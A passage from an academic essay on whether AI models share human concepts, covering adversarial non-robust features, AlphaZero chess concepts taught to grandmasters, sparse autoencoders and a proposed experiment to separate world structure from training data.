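| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The last row is the most striking, because the classifier could do well only by learning from the changes that people can't see. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a classifier that learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats. In the second row, a little information from visible features may have leaked into the results.

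Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others with different designs. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers having learned similar non-robust features. If so, agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can converge on features that no person uses.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects these findings with Goodman's riddle about green and grue. The features look gerrymandered to us, but they work on new pictures, as we expect of a projectible property. They may be real patterns that we miss because our eyes aren't sharp enough or we can't take in details spread across a whole picture. Buckner asks whether we would use them in our own categories if we could recognise them. He also calls for a theory of artefacts, since a feature can be predictive without being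 a pattern in the things themselves. For example, if all the cat photographs in a collection came from one brand of camera, traces of the camera would predict "cat" very well.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with features that people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they look, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the whole account of non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which come from one network's blind spots. Not every strange response is therefore evidence of an unfamiliar category, and an interpreter would have to check whether other networks learn the feature and whether it still predicts anything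 on pictures from a different source.

### Unfamiliar concepts that people can learn

People can lack a concept and still be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play it chose with those it rejected, and searched for directions in its activations that separated the two.

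They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept only the concepts that it could learn and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also discarded the 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts that they could reconstruct from the activations for human games at least as well as from those for AlphaZero's own games.

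Four of the world's strongest grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards | Puzzles seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

One of the concepts combined improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that could later justify giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces. A grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's plans "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles about this concept at first, and two of four new ones after studying.

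With so few puzzles, some of the improvement could be due to chance, practice or easier positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The study also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but a player can choose that move for a different reason. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle but missed part of the plan behind it, then chose the wrong move in a later puzzle about the same concept. Because of the filtering, the study provides little evidence about the concepts that the earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn.

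Still, the results suggest that what seems unnatural to experts today is a poor guide to what they could learn to understand. An interpreter who can't find a good human description for one of a model's categories could therefore study examples of it before concluding that its content is alien. AlphaZero also provides some of the best evidence that convergence doesn't require human data. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the system never learned from human games. But AlphaZero and people play by the same rules, and few things in ordinary life are as clearly defined as winning a game.

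### No single list of features

If each model had one definite list of basic features, an interpreter could use it to measure what is simple for that model. The contents that need the fewest features would be the most natural for that model. Many researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

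Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether this method finds a complete list of features that can't be divided further, and found that the lists were incomplete. When they trained sparse autoencoders on the features of other sparse autoencoders, features from a larger one often split into combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a larger autoencoder might have a single feature for poodles where a smaller one combines "dog" and "curly". They suggest either looking for another method or choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

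This brings back the problem of choosing basic terms. "Helpful" might be one feature in one list and a combination of several in another, and which of two contents counts as more natural could change with the autoencoder's size. Some comparisons could still hold, because one content might need fewer features than another in every list. The finding also concerns only one method, and a better one might find a unique set of features. For now, an interpreter can't identify a model's basic categories simply by looking at its activations.

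### Separating the world from the data

The convergence that researchers have found has at least three possible explanations. The world may contain real similarities that any capable learner will discover. Models may have learned human categories from text, labels and photographs that people produced. Or networks may share a preference for certain patterns, whatever the world is like. Huh and colleagues mention another human influence, that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people.

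An interpreter can sometimes use human judgements whether models share our categories because of real similarities in the world or because they learned the categories from our text. Even if they learned them from text, those judgements are a good guide to a model's contents as long as it deals with familiar cases. The explanation matters when the model meets new cases or learns by trial and error. Real similarities could still guide it then, but the text it learned from may not show how people would classify something nobody has described.

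Researchers could separate the explanations by controlling both the world and the descriptions. For example, they could simulate stones that differ in colour and texture. In one world, colour would indicate the type of mineral, which determines a stone's weight, hardness and reaction to acid, while texture would be unrelated to any of these. In a second world, colour and texture would swap roles. There would also be two sets of descriptions, one describing the stones by colour and the other by texture. Researchers would train networks of several designs on films of people testing the stones, together with one set of descriptions, using all four combinations of world and descriptions. Then they would measure which stones each network treats as similar.

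| Explanation of convergence | If we change the world | If we change the village |
|---|---|---|
| Real similarities in the world | The groupings change | The groupings stay the same |
| Human categories in the training data | The groupings stay the same | The groupings change |
| A preference shared by the networks | The groupings stay the same | The groupings stay the same |

The result would probably be mixed, but it would show how much each factor contributes. We could also show the films to people who know neither village's language and see whether they and the networks sort new stones alike.

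Even if every network in the first world grouped the stones by colour, we wouldn't know whether the networks' states represented colour or mineral type, because the two always go together in that world. To find out, we would have to show the networks a stone painted to look like the other mineral and see whether they predicted its weight from its colour or from its reaction to acid.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on helpfulness, with two groups of raters in place of the villages. One group would reward answers that solve the user's problem, and the other answers that please the user. If the assistant's groupings simply followed the raters, we could expect it to share our idea of help only in the kinds of cases they had rated.
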